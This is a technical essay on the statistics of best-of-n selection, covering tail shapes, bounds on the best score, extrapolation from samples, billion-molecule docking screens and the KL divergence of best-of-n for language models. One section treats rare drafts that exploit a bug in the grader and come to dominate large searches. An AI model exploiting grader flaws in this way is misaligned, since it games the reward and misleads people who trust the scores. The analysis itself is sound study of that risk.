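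Berman's condition is close to necessary. If r_k × ln k tends to a positive constant, the best score's limiting distribution is that of a Gumbel variable plus an independent normal variable. If r_k falls steadily to zero but r_k × ln k grows without bound, the best score has a normal limit, because the shared part of the scores dominates. *A Note on the Dependence Conditions for Stationary Normal Sequences* (Choi, 2015) shows that a weaker condition gives the same limit as Berman's. The weaker condition requires only that high scores in distant stretches of the sequence be nearly independent.

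Even strong correlation between neighbours does not lower the best score in the limit. If a normal candidate scores u, a neighbour with correlation r has an expected score of r × u, which is (1 − r) × u short of u. That shortfall grows with u, so at high enough scores neighbours almost never exceed the threshold together. For u = 4.75, the typical best of a million, the chance that the neighbour also exceeds u is 0.3% when r = 0.5 but still 14% when r = 0.9.

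Strong correlations can therefore matter at any practical n even though theta is 1. *The Rate of Convergence of Extremes of Stationary Normal Sequences* (Rootzén, 1981) bounds the error in probability from treating the candidates as independent. If the largest correlation is rho, the error is roughly of the order n^(−(1 − rho)/(1 + rho)). At a million candidates this expression is 0.01 for rho = 0.5 and 0.48 for rho = 0.9, so for rho = 0.9 the limit is little guarantee that treating the candidates as independent is accurate.

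### Power-law scores keep their clusters

Consider a chain in which each score is c times the previous one plus fresh noise, with c between 0 and 1. If the noise is normal, theta is 1 for every such c. Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some Variations on the Extremal Index*, contrast this with noise that follows Student's t distribution with alpha degrees of freedom, for which

theta = 1 − c^alpha.

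Leadbetter and Rootzén explain the difference. Each score is a weighted sum of past noise terms, with weights 1, c, c² and so on. Under a power law, a very high score almost always comes from one huge noise term, which also adds c, c² and so on times its size to the following scores. If the first score is far above the threshold, several of the next scores are above it too. When the noise has a tail like e^(−x^p) with p above 1, as with the normal, a very high score needs many moderately large noise terms to coincide, and this coincidence nearly always ends before another candidate scores as high.

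With c = 0.9 and alpha = 3, theta is 0.27, so the best of a million candidates scores as high as the best of 270,000 independent ones with the same score distribution. That is about 35% lower than the best of a million independent candidates. The reduction is 90% with alpha = 1 and only 4% with alpha = 10.

A heavy tail alone doesn't cause this. If p is below 1, a high score again comes from one large noise term, but theta is still 1 in this chain. Because a(n) is small compared with the score, the next score, at 90% of the first, is many units of a(n) lower. Theta falls below 1 only if several weights tie for the largest. If k weights tie, theta is 1/k.

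### Two ceilings that don't need independence

A searcher may not know the tail of the score distribution or how the candidates' scores depend on each other. A limit on the spread of each candidate's score is still enough to give an upper bound on the average best score.

A score with mean zero is sub-Gaussian with parameter sigma if the average of e^(sX) is at most e^(s² sigma²/2) for every s. For a normal score the two are equal, with sigma as its standard deviation. In general sigma is at least the standard deviation and may be larger. For any n such scores,

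average best ≤ sigma √(2 ln n).

To prove it, pick any s > 0 and let M be the best score. By Jensen's inequality, e raised to the average of sM is at most the average of e^(sM). Since e^(sM) is one of the n numbers e^(sX_i), it is at most their sum. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the terms are independent, so

e^(s × average best) ≤ n e^(s² sigma²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives

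average best ≤ (ln n)/s + s sigma²/2,

and the choice s = √(2 ln n)/sigma makes the right side as small as possible, which gives the bound. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, uses KL divergence to tighten it slightly for independent candidates.

For a million candidates the bound is 5.26 sigma, while the best of a million independent normal scores averages 4.86 sigma. The total of 50 independent uniform marks, discussed earlier, is sub-Gaussian with sigma equal to its standard deviation, so its bound is 35.7, not far above the typical best of 34.5.

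The same argument works for any score for which the average of e^(sX) is finite for some s > 0. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) shows that if this average is at most M(s) for every candidate, the average best is at most (ln n + ln M(s))/s. We can then choose the s that makes this bound smallest. For a million exponential scores, the bound is 17.7, while the average best is 14.4 if the scores are independent.

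Power-law scores need a different bound, because e^(sX) then has an infinite average for every s > 0. Suppose that the average of |X|^p is finite for some p ≥ 1, and call it m_p. The pth power of the best score's size is at most the sum of |X_i|^p over all candidates, so its average is at most n × m_p. Taking the pth root and using Jensen's inequality again gives

average best ≤ (n × m_p)^(1/p).

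The upper bound grows like n^(1/p). A power law with tail index alpha has finite moments of every order p below alpha, so choosing p close to alpha brings the bound's growth rate as close as we like to the true rate, n^(1/alpha). For a million Pareto scores with alpha = 3, the best choice of p is about 2.8, which gives a bound of 364. The average best score for independent candidates is 135.

For lighter tails, raising p as n grows gives a tighter bound. The pth moment of an exponential score is p!, so with p = 16 the upper bound for a million exponential scores is 16.1, lower than the 17.7 from the previous method.

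### The Hartley–David–Gumbel bound

If a searcher knows only the mean and the standard deviation, the moment bound with p = 2 gives a ceiling of √n standard deviations above the mean. Independence makes a somewhat lower ceiling possible:

average best ≤ mean + sigma × (n − 1)/√(2n − 1),

where sigma is now simply the standard deviation. Two papers in the March 1954 issue of the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* derived it: Hartley and David (1954), in *Universal Bounds for Mean Range and Extreme Observation*, and Gumbel (1954), in *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range*. Later work, such as Balakrishnan (1990), in *Improving the hartley-David-Gumbel bound for the mean of extreme order statistics*, names it after all three.

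There is a short proof using percentiles. Let x(u) be the score at percentile u. A single candidate's percentile has density 1 and the winner's has density n u^(n−1), so

average best − mean = ∫ (x(u) − mean) × (n u^(n−1) − 1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral of a product is at most the square root of the product of the integrals of the two squares. The first square integrates to sigma², and the second to n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

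The two sides are equal only when x(u) − mean is proportional to n u^(n−1) − 1, so this distribution attains the bound. For n = 100, more than 95% of candidates fall below the mean, nearly all by about 0.14 standard deviations or less. The remaining 4.5% are spread between the mean and a maximum 14.1 standard deviations above it. The best of 100 averages 7.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for a normal distribution.

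The worst-case distribution has a different shape for each n and is always bounded. If we drew a million candidates from the worst-case distribution for n = 100, the best would score 14.1, far below the ceiling of 707 for a million. For any single distribution with finite variance, the average best grows more slowly than √n in the long run, so it cannot keep up with the ceiling.

Knowing that the distribution is symmetric lowers the ceiling by a factor of about √2 for large n. Gumbel credits Moriguti with the symmetric case. Allowing dependence between candidates raises the original ceiling by about the same factor, to √(n − 1) standard deviations. The chance that the winner comes from any given slice of the percentile range is at most n times the width of the slice, so the density of the winner's percentile never exceeds n. The second integral in the proof is therefore at most n − 1, which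 gives the new ceiling. The candidates reach it if one of them, picked at random, scores √(n − 1) and all the others score −1/√(n − 1).

| What is known about the scores | Independent? | Ceiling at n = 100 | Ceiling at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, sigma = 1 | not required | 3.03 | 5.26 |
| Standard deviation 1, fourth moment 3 (as for a normal) | not required | 4.16 | 41.6 |
| Standard deviation 1, symmetric | yes | 5.0 | 500 |
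| Standard deviation 1 | yes | 7.0 | 707 |
| Standard deviation 1 | not required | 9.9 | 1,000 |

All the ceilings are in standard deviations above the mean. Knowing about the tail lowers the ceiling far more than knowing about the dependence. When the scores are known to be normal, dependence can barely raise the average best. The most favourable arrangement spaces the candidates evenly across the percentile range, so that exactly one is always in the top 1/n. For a million candidates, this raises the average best from 4.86 under independence to 4.95.

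The factor in the Hartley–David–Gumbel bound also measures how strongly best-of-n selection changes the source's output. The chi-squared divergence between two distributions is the average, over the original one, of the squared difference between their density ratio and 1. For best-of-n with continuous scores, that ratio is n u^(n−1), so the divergence is exactly the second integral in the proof, and the bound is sigma times the square root of the divergence. Mroueh lists (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) as the general upper bound on the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n. The same proof applies to any other quantity attached to the candidates, so selecting on a proxy can't raise the average true value by more than the true value's standard deviation times the same factor.

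These bounds require little information about the distribution, but a small sample may not provide even that much. Suppose one draft in a million scores 1,000 and the rest score 0. The standard deviation is 1, and the best of a million independent drafts averages 632, close to the upper bound of 707. A sample of 1,000 drafts would contain only zeros 99.9% of the time, and estimating the standard deviation from such a sample would give an upper bound of zero.

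## Predicting the best of many candidates from a small sample

Suppose a searcher has graded 1,000 drafts and wants to predict the best score among a million before grading the rest. The searcher doesn't know the score distribution F, so the prediction for a large search of N candidates has to come from the m scores already collected.

For a search no larger than the sample, the scores give the answer without any theory of tails. Number them from lowest to highest, x_1 to x_m, and imagine drawing n of them at random. The score x_j is the best of the n if the draw includes it and takes the other n − 1 scores from the j − 1 below it. The average best score over all possible draws is therefore the sum, over j from n to m, of

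x_j × C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Gui and colleagues use the same formula, with correctness in place of the score, to trace best-of-n at every n up to the size of a pool of answers. It is right on average, but it becomes noisy as n approaches m, because the highest score alone has a weight of n/m. At n = m the prediction is simply the highest score in the sample.

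Beyond m, the searcher has to decide how the tail continues.

### Fitting the tail above a threshold

A good way to start is to plot the logarithm of the tail, ln(i/m) for the ith highest score, against the score. Exponential scores give a straight line. The curve bends downwards for normal scores, drops steeply near the maximum for bounded scores, and flattens out for heavy tails. If it becomes straight when the scores are also on a logarithmic axis, the tail is a power law and the slope is −alpha.

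Since 1 − F(q(N)) = 1/N, predicting q(N) means extending the curve down to a height of −ln N. With 1,000 scores, the data end at −6.9, and the best of a million lies at −13.8, so the lower half of the curve has to be extrapolated. The last few points are also unreliable. At the highest score, the true curve lies between 1.1 above and 3.0 below the plotted point in 90% of samples.

To extend the curve, choose a high threshold u and keep only the k scores above it. By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, a result from the mid-1970s, the amount y by which a score exceeds a high threshold approximately follows one family of curves, the generalized Pareto law, whenever the scores belong to one of the three domains of attraction:

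P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + xi y/s)^(−1/xi).

Here xi is the shape parameter and s is a scale that depends on the threshold. When xi is zero, the right side is e^(−y/s). Statisticians usually estimate s and xi by maximum likelihood, but there is a quick method that needs only the average and variance of the k excesses. Let r be the squared average divided by the variance. Then

xi ≈ (1 − r)/2 and s ≈ average excess × (1 + r)/2.

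The quick method is unreliable for heavy tails with xi above about 1/4, because the sample variance of the excesses then varies too much from sample to sample.

A fraction k/m of the sample exceeds u. Multiplying this by the generalized Pareto tail and setting the result equal to 1/N gives the prediction:

q(N) ≈ u + (s/xi) × ((Nk/m)^xi − 1),

or u + s ln(Nk/m) when xi is zero.

The prediction is very sensitive to xi. Extrapolating from the top 50 of 1,000 scores to a million candidates makes Nk/m equal to 50,000. The predicted best score is then 6.6s above the threshold if xi is −0.1, 10.8s if xi is 0, and 19.5s if xi is 0.1. The standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of xi is about (1 + xi)/√k, or 0.14 here, so a sample of this size is too small to distinguish these three values.

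The prediction therefore needs an interval. A common choice is the profile-likelihood interval. To compute it, we find the best-fitting curve for each possible value of q(N) and keep the values whose curves have a log-likelihood within 1.35 of the maximum. This gives a 90% interval, which usually extends much further above the estimate than below it. The interval covers only uncertainty about q(N). The winner of a single search also varies around q(N), and it falls between q(N/3) and q(19.5N) in 90% of searches. Neither range accounts for the tail changing shape beyond the sample.

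### Where to put the threshold

A low threshold keeps many scores, but some come from the body of the distribution, where the generalized Pareto law fits poorly, and this biases the estimate. A high threshold removes that bias but leaves few scores to estimate from. The table shows both effects for normal scores, using the quick method. The true q(N) for a million candidates is 4.75.

| Scores kept | Predicted q(1 million), given unlimited data | Number kept from 1,000 | Standard error of xi with 1,000 scores |
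|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 3.79 | 200 | 0.07 |
| Top 5% | 4.37 | 50 | 0.14 |
| Top 1% | 4.62 | 10 | 0.30 |

Using the top 20% of scores gives a precise but badly wrong prediction, while using the top 1% makes the bias small but leaves only ten scores, far too few to estimate xi reliably. A larger sample allows a higher threshold and still leaves enough scores above it. Analysts often plot the estimate of xi against k and look for a range where it stays level, but normal and lognormal scores may have no such range because their local shape keeps changing however high the threshold goes.

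### The Hill estimator

For power-law tails there is a simpler estimator, which Bruce Hill published in 1975. Let u be the (k + 1)th highest score. The Hill estimate, H, is the average of ln(x/u) over the k scores x above u. It estimates 1/alpha, because the logarithm of a Pareto score, measured from the threshold, is exponential with average 1/alpha. The prediction is then

q(N) ≈ u × (Nk/m)^H.

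The standard error of H is about H/√k. With alpha = 3 and the top 50 of 1,000 scores, the predicted best of a million is within a factor of 2.3 of the true value in about 90% of samples. If the true value is 100, that means a prediction between 43 and 230.

This precision depends on the tail being a power law, and the Hill estimate can't test that because it is positive for any sample. For the top 50 of 1,000 exponential scores, it averages about 0.26, which looks like a power law with alpha = 3.8. The predicted best of a million would then be 51, but the correct figure is 13.8. The estimate also changes if we add a constant to every score, even though the search stays the same, which matters for graders whose zero point is arbitrary. The generalized Pareto fit doesn't have this defect.

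### Language-model scores with a normal tail

If we know more about the tail, we can replace the generalized Pareto law with a more specific one. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) assumes that the top scores follow a normal curve, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

Their evidence comes from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest. They took two partial solutions by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, had the model finish each one 5,000 times, and scored the answers with a reward model. The full set of scores departed visibly from a normal distribution, but the top 20% closely followed the upper part of a normal curve. When they plotted observed quantiles against predicted ones, R² for the two partial solutions was 0.985 and 0.971 using all the scores, and 0.996 and 0.999 using only the top 20%. Histograms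 for nine more partial solutions from the same contest looked similar, with irregular bodies and normal-looking tails.

That is decent evidence about one model on one kind of problem, up to the top 1 in 5,000. However, R² is a weak test because both sets of quantiles are in increasing order, so even a mediocre fit gets a high value. The few highest scores also barely affect R², though they matter most for extrapolation.

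The algorithm starts from a fraction a of candidates for which the normal tail is supposed to hold. Li and colleagues set a to 20% and use only the top a/2 of the sample, to stay clear of the boundary. Let z be the standard normal score that a fraction a/2 of draws exceed. Draws above z have an average of

lambda = f(z)/(a/2)

and a variance of delta = 1 + z × lambda − lambda², where f is the normal density. Matching these to the average and standard deviation of the scores kept gives

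sigma = (standard deviation of the kept scores)/√delta,

mu = (average of the kept scores) − lambda × sigma.

The predicted average best of N candidates is mu + sigma × E(N), where E(N) is the average best of N standard normal scores. If only the top 10% of standard normal scores are kept, their average, lambda, is 1.755 and their standard deviation, √delta, is 0.411. The predicted best of a million candidates is therefore 7.6 of the kept scores' standard deviations above their average.

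Li and colleagues prove that, for large enough m, the error is at most

c × (√(ln N × ln(1/p)/m) + (1 − a/2)^N)

with probability at least 1 − p, where the constant c depends on a, sigma and a bound on the average squared score. The first term comes from estimating mu and sigma. Both errors shrink like 1/√m, and the error in sigma gets multiplied by E(N), which is at most √(2 ln N). The second term covers searches in which no candidate reaches the tail, and it is negligible for large N.

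Under these assumptions, extrapolating far loses little accuracy, because going from a thousand candidates to a million multiplies √(ln N) by only 1.4. If the tail is exactly normal, 1,000 scores are enough to predict the average best of a million with a standard error of about 0.35 sigma.

The prediction depends mostly on the assumption that the tail stays normal however far out it goes. Suppose the scores are exponential, and we apply the algorithm to the top 10% with unlimited data. It predicts an average best of 6.9 for 1,000 candidates, where the true value is 7.5, and 10.9 for a million, where the true value is 14.4. Collecting more scores and refitting the top 10% wouldn't shrink this error.

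The predictions can still help in choosing between options. Li and colleagues used them to decide which of several 100-token partial solutions should get the rest of a search budget. With a budget of 500 answers per problem, picking the partial solution with the highest predicted best score gave a total reward of 91.2 over the contest, compared with 61.5 for picking the one with the highest average. Their standard setting for that budget draws 50 answers from each of five partial solutions, so each prediction is based on about five tail scores, which is far too few to predict a best score precisely but apparently enough to improve the choice.

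### What a sample can't rule out

If none of m independent candidates has some property, the property may still occur in up to about 3/m of all candidates, at 95% confidence. A sample of 1,000 drafts can therefore miss a kind of draft that occurs 0.3% of the time. A search of a million drafts would contain about 3,000 of that kind, and if they score highly enough, one of them will be the best.

Gui and colleagues prove a lemma of this kind about the true value of the winner. Take two cases in which the average true value at each score percentile is the same, except within the top fraction d. If true values span a range R, the average true value of the best of n differs between the two cases by at most

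R × (1 − (1 − d)^n) ≤ R × n × d.

The cases differ only when the best candidate comes from the top fraction d, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − d)^n. If d is one in a million, that probability is about 0.1% for 1,000 candidates and 10% for 100,000, so the difference is hard to detect until n gets close to 1/d.

The same probability applies to the score itself. If we alter only the top fraction d of the score distribution, the best of n candidates can change only if at least one of them lands there. But when scores are unbounded, no R limits the size of that change. Earlier, attaching a power-law tail to a normal distribution at three standard deviations roughly doubled the typical best of a billion, yet a sample of 1,000 contains only one or two scores from the altered part.

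Gui and colleagues also show that no pool of answers is large enough to show that selection will keep helping beyond the pool's own size, and they advise never extrapolating a rising curve past that point. Li and colleagues do extrapolate past it, for the score. The two results are compatible because the error bound holds only if the tail stays normal, which no sample can establish. Support for that assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the grader computes its scores. For example, a grader that adds up 50 marks between 0 and 1 can't give a score above 50, so we know without sampling any drafts that its scores can't follow a power law up to a million.

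### When a rare second population takes over

The most worrying change to a tail is a rare second kind of candidate, such as drafts that exploit a bug in the grader. Let a fraction eps of candidates belong to this second population, with tail T1(x), and let the rest have tail T0(x). The chance that a candidate exceeds x is

(1 − eps) × T0(x) + eps × T1(x).

Among candidates above x, the second population makes up half when its term equals the first one. Call that score x*. The search starts to return the second population about half the time when q(N) reaches x*, which happens at

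N* = 1/(2 × eps × T1(x*)).

We can also think of this as two searches, one over about N ordinary candidates and the other over eps × N unusual ones. The takeover happens when the best unusual candidate typically scores higher than the best ordinary one.

Suppose ordinary scores are standard normal, and one candidate in 100,000 is unusual, with a score drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 3 instead of 0. A sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of containing an unusual candidate. A search of 100,000 typically contains one, but its score is around 3 and many ordinary candidates beat it. Unusual candidates take over at a search size of about 2.7 million. At a billion, about 98.5% of searches return an unusual candidate, and the typical best score is 6.7, compared with 6.0 if every candidate were ordinary.

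The second population doesn't need a higher average. If one candidate in 1,000 comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and twice the standard deviation, that distribution takes over at about 25,000 candidates. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one such candidate, probably with an unremarkable score.

How easily this happens also depends on the ordinary tail. If both populations have exponential tails with the same scale, and the second is shifted up by D, its share among high scorers settles at a constant. With eps at one in 100,000, that share reaches half only if D is at least 11.5. If both tails are normal, a shift of 3 is enough in a large enough search, because normal tails thin out so quickly. A second population with a heavier tail than the first always takes over eventually, and making it rarer only delays this. Under Gui and colleagues' bound, halving eps doubles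 the number of candidates for which the second population's effect is guaranteed to stay below a given size.

### What happened when chemists docked a billion molecules

In drug discovery, molecular docking programs fit a three-dimensional model of a molecule into a pocket of a protein and score the fit. Chemical suppliers now list billions of molecules that nobody has made but that they could readily synthesize. Chemists can afford to test perhaps a few hundred, so they use docking scores to choose which ones to test.

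Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet measured how the best docking scores improve as the library grows (*Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, 2023). They docked 344 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, over 1.3 billion against the sigma-2 receptor and over 1.6 billion against the 5HT2A serotonin receptor. They then drew 30 random subsets of each library at each size, from 100,000 molecules up to a billion where the library was large enough, and recorded the scores of the top 5,000 molecules in each subset.

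Those scores improved steadily for all three receptors. Above a million molecules, each tenfold increase in library size brought the same gain, which is the growth law for an exponential tail. The score in 5,000th place among N molecules is close to q(N/5,000), so as the subsets grew from 100,000 to a billion, that place moved from the top 1 in 20 to the top 1 in 200,000, a range of four factors of ten in the tail.

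The single best score improved faster than the rest of the top 5,000, and the gap widened in the larger subsets. If the exponential tail had continued, the best score would have gained the same amount per tenfold increase in subset size as the others. The 30 repeats do little to rule out a fluke at the largest size, because a random billion out of 1.3 billion molecules contains the library's top scorer about three times in four. But Lyu and colleagues also examined the molecules and found that they scored so well because of errors in the scoring program, not because they fit the receptor unusually well.

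The errors varied by receptor. For D4, the top molecules were bent into strained shapes. For sigma-2, the program underestimated the energy needed to strip water from some molecules, and for sigma-2 and 5HT2A it gave some molecules the wrong partial charges or put hydrogen atoms in the wrong places. In the sigma-2 screen of 1.3 billion molecules, over 98% of the top 100 had misplaced hydrogens. Beyond the top 100,000, such artifacts almost disappeared.

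A forecast from the 5,000 best scores in a modest library would therefore have been accurate for the ordinary molecules but poor for the winner. When a winner beats a well-supported forecast by a wide margin, that is a good reason to inspect it before accepting the result.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the takeover with an example in which 0.001% of molecules are artifacts and all of them rank at the top. A library of a million molecules then has 10 artifacts, and a library of a billion has 10,000. If a laboratory tested the top 100 molecules, 10 of its tests would be on artifacts with the smaller library, and all 100 would be with the larger one. Checks beforehand are unlikely to help, because a control set of 2,000 random molecules would contain an artifact only 2% of the time. The researchers also simulated mixtures with a normal distribution for ordinary molecules and either an extreme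 value or a uniform distribution for artifacts. In both versions, artifacts came to dominate the top as the library grew.

They propose testing 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000, and so on in tenfold bands down to rank one million, instead of testing only the very top. In the simulations, this cut the share of artifacts from 100% to between 25% and 50% for the larger libraries. It loses few binders if molecules a bit further down are nearly as likely to bind. Earlier experiments on D4 and sigma-2, each with about 500 molecules, suggest that they are, since the share that bound levelled off above a certain score. Rescoring the top molecules with a second program could also help if that program has different flaws. Neither remedy deals with ordinary scoring errors, which put molecules somewhat too high throughout the list.

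### Later tests of larger libraries

Larger libraries have still produced better results, despite artifacts at the very top. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares two screens against AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme. One screened 99 million molecules and tested 44, and the other screened 1.7 billion and tested 1,521. The larger screen had twice the hit rate (the share of tested molecules that work) and found more potent inhibitors. It also found 50 times as many inhibitors, mostly because it tested far more molecules. When the researchers drew smaller samples from the 1,521 results, the hit rate became stable only after several hundred tests, so the hit rate from the first screen is very uncertain.

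Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, extended the comparison to 13.2 billion molecules and reported hit rates of 2%, 25% and 37% for the three library sizes. The increase from 2% to 25% is much larger than the doubling reported in 2025 for the first two library sizes, so the size of the improvement evidently depends on how potent a molecule must be to count as a hit and on which molecules are compared. The 2% rate is one hit among 44 molecules, which is compatible with a true rate from under 0.1% to 12%.

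The step from 1.7 billion to 13.2 billion molecules is better supported. Mailhot and colleagues compared 187 tested molecules from each library and found 27 inhibitors stronger than 13 micromolar among those from the larger library, compared with 11 among those from the smaller. The best inhibitor from the larger library had a potency of 220 nanomolar, compared with 860 nanomolar for the best from the smaller (lower is stronger).

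These successes are consistent with the 98% figure because the chemists avoided the range of scores where artifacts are concentrated. In Mailhot and colleagues' experience, artifacts begin to appear within the top-scoring 1 in a million. The chemists spread their tests over the top 1 in 250,000, about 50,000 molecules, and inspected the candidates before ordering any. They also considered only negatively charged molecules, since AmpC binds almost nothing else. In the earlier screen of 1.7 billion, most of the top scorers without that charge had owed their high scores to flaws in the scoring program.

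Aiming at a fixed fraction of the library also makes extrapolation unnecessary. To find the score that one molecule in 250,000 exceeds, Mailhot and colleagues docked a random 1% of the library, or 132 million molecules, and took the cutoff directly from those scores. About 526 molecules in the sample were above the cutoff, which is enough to estimate its rarity to within about 4%. They recommend a sample at least 100 times the inverse of the target fraction. Finding the score of the single best of 13.2 billion molecules without extrapolation would require docking the whole library.

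The results for another protein are more mixed. Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026), in *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, docked 7 million molecules and later 2.6 billion. The best molecule from the larger library was at least 14 times as potent as the best from the smaller one, but the overall hit rate was about 17% in both (6 of 34 molecules tested and 49 of 290). The larger library did better only among the highest-scoring molecules. The comparison is imperfect because the two screens used different shapes of the receptor and the first tested only 34 molecules. Testing 290 would by itself tend to turn up a more potent best one. They found about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules in the larger library, but describe the correlation between docking score and measured potency as very weak.

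## What extra search effort buys

Increasing the number of candidates from one million to ten million cuts the chance that the next one beats the best so far to about a tenth of what it was, whether the tail is thin or thick. Let Z be the best score among the first n candidates and F the distribution function of the scores, so that the next candidate beats Z with probability 1 − F(Z). Jones (2022) proves in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that, for any continuous score, n times this probability approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1 as n grows. For large n, the chance of an improvement is therefore roughly 1/n times a random factor with mean 1. The best score has to rise further to produce the same drop in this chance when the tail is thicker.

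The table applies this to six distributions. One is the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans and which has an even thinner tail than the normal. The last column assumes that the number of candidates grows at a constant percentage rate g over time t, so n = e^(gt).

| Score | Candidates needed for a typical best of x | Gain from 1 million to 10 million | Candidates needed to double the typical best of a million | Typical best over time |
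|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1/(1 − x) | gap to 1 shrinks by 90% | impossible | gap to 1 is e^(−gt) |
| Gompertz | exp(e^x − 1) | 0.14 | 10^95 | about ln(gt) |
| Normal | about 2.5x × e^(x²/2) | 0.45 | 10^21 | about √(2gt) |
| Exponential | e^x | 2.3 | 10^12 | gt |
| Lognormal, sigma = 1 | as for a normal score of ln x | 56% | 39 million | about exp(√(2gt)) |
| Power law, alpha = 3 | x³ | 115% | 8 million | e^(gt/3) |

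The fourth column varies most. Doubling the best score takes eight times as many candidates for the power law and a million billion times as many for the normal distribution.

### Budgets that keep growing

Suppose the number of candidates starts at a million and doubles every year. The typical best normal score rises from 4.75 to 6.0 after ten years and 7.0 after twenty. Over the same periods, the typical best exponential score rises from 13.8 to 20.7 and then 27.7, and the typical best power-law score with alpha = 3 rises from 100 to about 1,000 and then 10,000. The best power-law score therefore grows by a steady percentage each year, while the yearly gains in the best normal score shrink even though the number of candidates grows exponentially.

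In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model of technological progress, each new idea is a random draw of productivity, and the economy uses the best idea so far. If research effort grows exponentially, productivity grows at a constant percentage rate only if the tail is a power law. With an exponential tail, productivity grows linearly, so its percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

Jones replies that the number of draws might grow much faster than the number of researchers. New ideas often combine old ones, and N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes. If N grows exponentially at rate g, then ln n also grows at rate g. The best score then grows at rate g if scores are exponentially distributed and at rate g/2 if they are normally distributed, with no need for a power law. If scores are lognormal, this many draws would make the growth rate itself explode.

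The weak point in this reply is the amount of evaluation it requires. Jones assumes that researchers learn the productivity of every recipe their ingredients allow. A hundred ingredients make about 10^30 recipes, too many to test one at a time, so researchers would need some way to judge whole families of recipes together.

The two models also differ in how often new ideas should beat the old ones. On average, n independent draws produce about ln n records, so records arrive at a rate equal to the growth rate of n. That rate is constant in Kortum's model and rises exponentially in Jones's. Kortum wanted to explain why American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 a year, 186,000 of them to Americans. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model this increase in patents would have made the economy grow eight times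 as fast, which didn't happen. The evidence favours Jones's model but isn't strong, because patent law changed after 1980 and a patented idea doesn't have to be better than everything before it. A separate count of "breakthrough" patents, identified from their text, rose more than twentyfold over the 20th century but was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980.

### The same winner under a different growth law

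Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so replacing every normal score s with e^s makes the scores lognormal without changing the winner. When the number of candidates rises from 100 to a million, the typical best normal score doubles, while the typical best lognormal score rises elevenfold. Jones uses the same change of scale to move between growth laws. The logarithm of a power-law score is exponentially distributed, so Kortum's steady percentage growth in productivity is straight-line growth in its logarithm.

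A heavy tail therefore spreads the top scores further apart without helping a search find rarer candidates. The wider spread matters when the units mean something outside the search, as they do for profit, running time and output per worker, where a doubling means the same thing whoever measures it. The scores of many reward models have no such units. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, point out that reward models trained on pairwise preferences learn only which answer to a given prompt is better, so their raw scores aren't comparable between prompts. They replace each score with its percentile, the chance of beating a fresh answer to the same prompt. On that scale every continuous source follows the uniform row of the table.

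The choice of scale can change how long a search should run. Suppose the searcher stops when another draft would add less than 0.0001 of a unit to the typical best score.

- On the percentile scale, from 0 to 1, the search stops at about 100 drafts.
- If the scores are normal and the unit is one standard deviation, it stops at about 2,750.
- If the searcher exponentiates those normal scores and counts in multiples of the median, it stops at about 175,000.

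The drafts and their ranking are the same in all three cases. We can't use a growth law to decide how much search effort to make without some idea of what a point is worth.

### Effort measured as information

The KL divergence between the distribution of selected outputs and the original distribution measures search effort independently of the score's units. It is the average, over the selected distribution, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, and is expressed in nats. For example, a searcher who keeps drawing until a candidate from the top 1% turns up makes each of those candidates 100 times as likely as before, which gives ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

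For best-of-n, the calculation is easiest in percentiles. A single candidate's percentile has density 1 and the winner's has density n u^(n−1), so the logarithm of the ratio is

ln n + (n − 1) ln u.

The winner's ln u averages −1/n, because the integral of ln u × n u^(n−1) from 0 to 1 is −1/n. Therefore

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base distribution is almost exactly ln n − 1. A search that always returned a candidate from the top 1/n would have a KL of ln n. The KL of best-of-n is about one nat lower because its winner sometimes ranks below the top 1/n.

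Many earlier papers treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound when the set of possible outputs is finite. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the grader prefers the second. Drawing more answers can at most double the second answer's probability, from 0.5 to 1, so the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws.

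The formula's error is negligible when the same output almost never appears twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no output has a probability above delta, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1) × delta. If no possible long draft has a probability above one in a trillion, the error for 1,000 drafts is at most about 0.000002 nats. Mroueh shows that the formula is still an upper bound when the set of outputs is infinite, and that it is exact when the score is continuous and determines the output.

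Ties for the top score also limit the KL divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that moving all the probability onto the top-scoring outputs takes −ln p nats, where p is their original share. If 5% of outputs get the top score, the limit is 3.0 nats, however large the search.

Reinforcement learning changes a model's outputs by training it rather than by selecting from n candidates, but the change can also be measured as a KL divergence from the original model. In OpenAI's early work on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n has a KL of about ln n − 1, so reaching 10 nats takes n ≈ e^11, or about 60,000 candidates.

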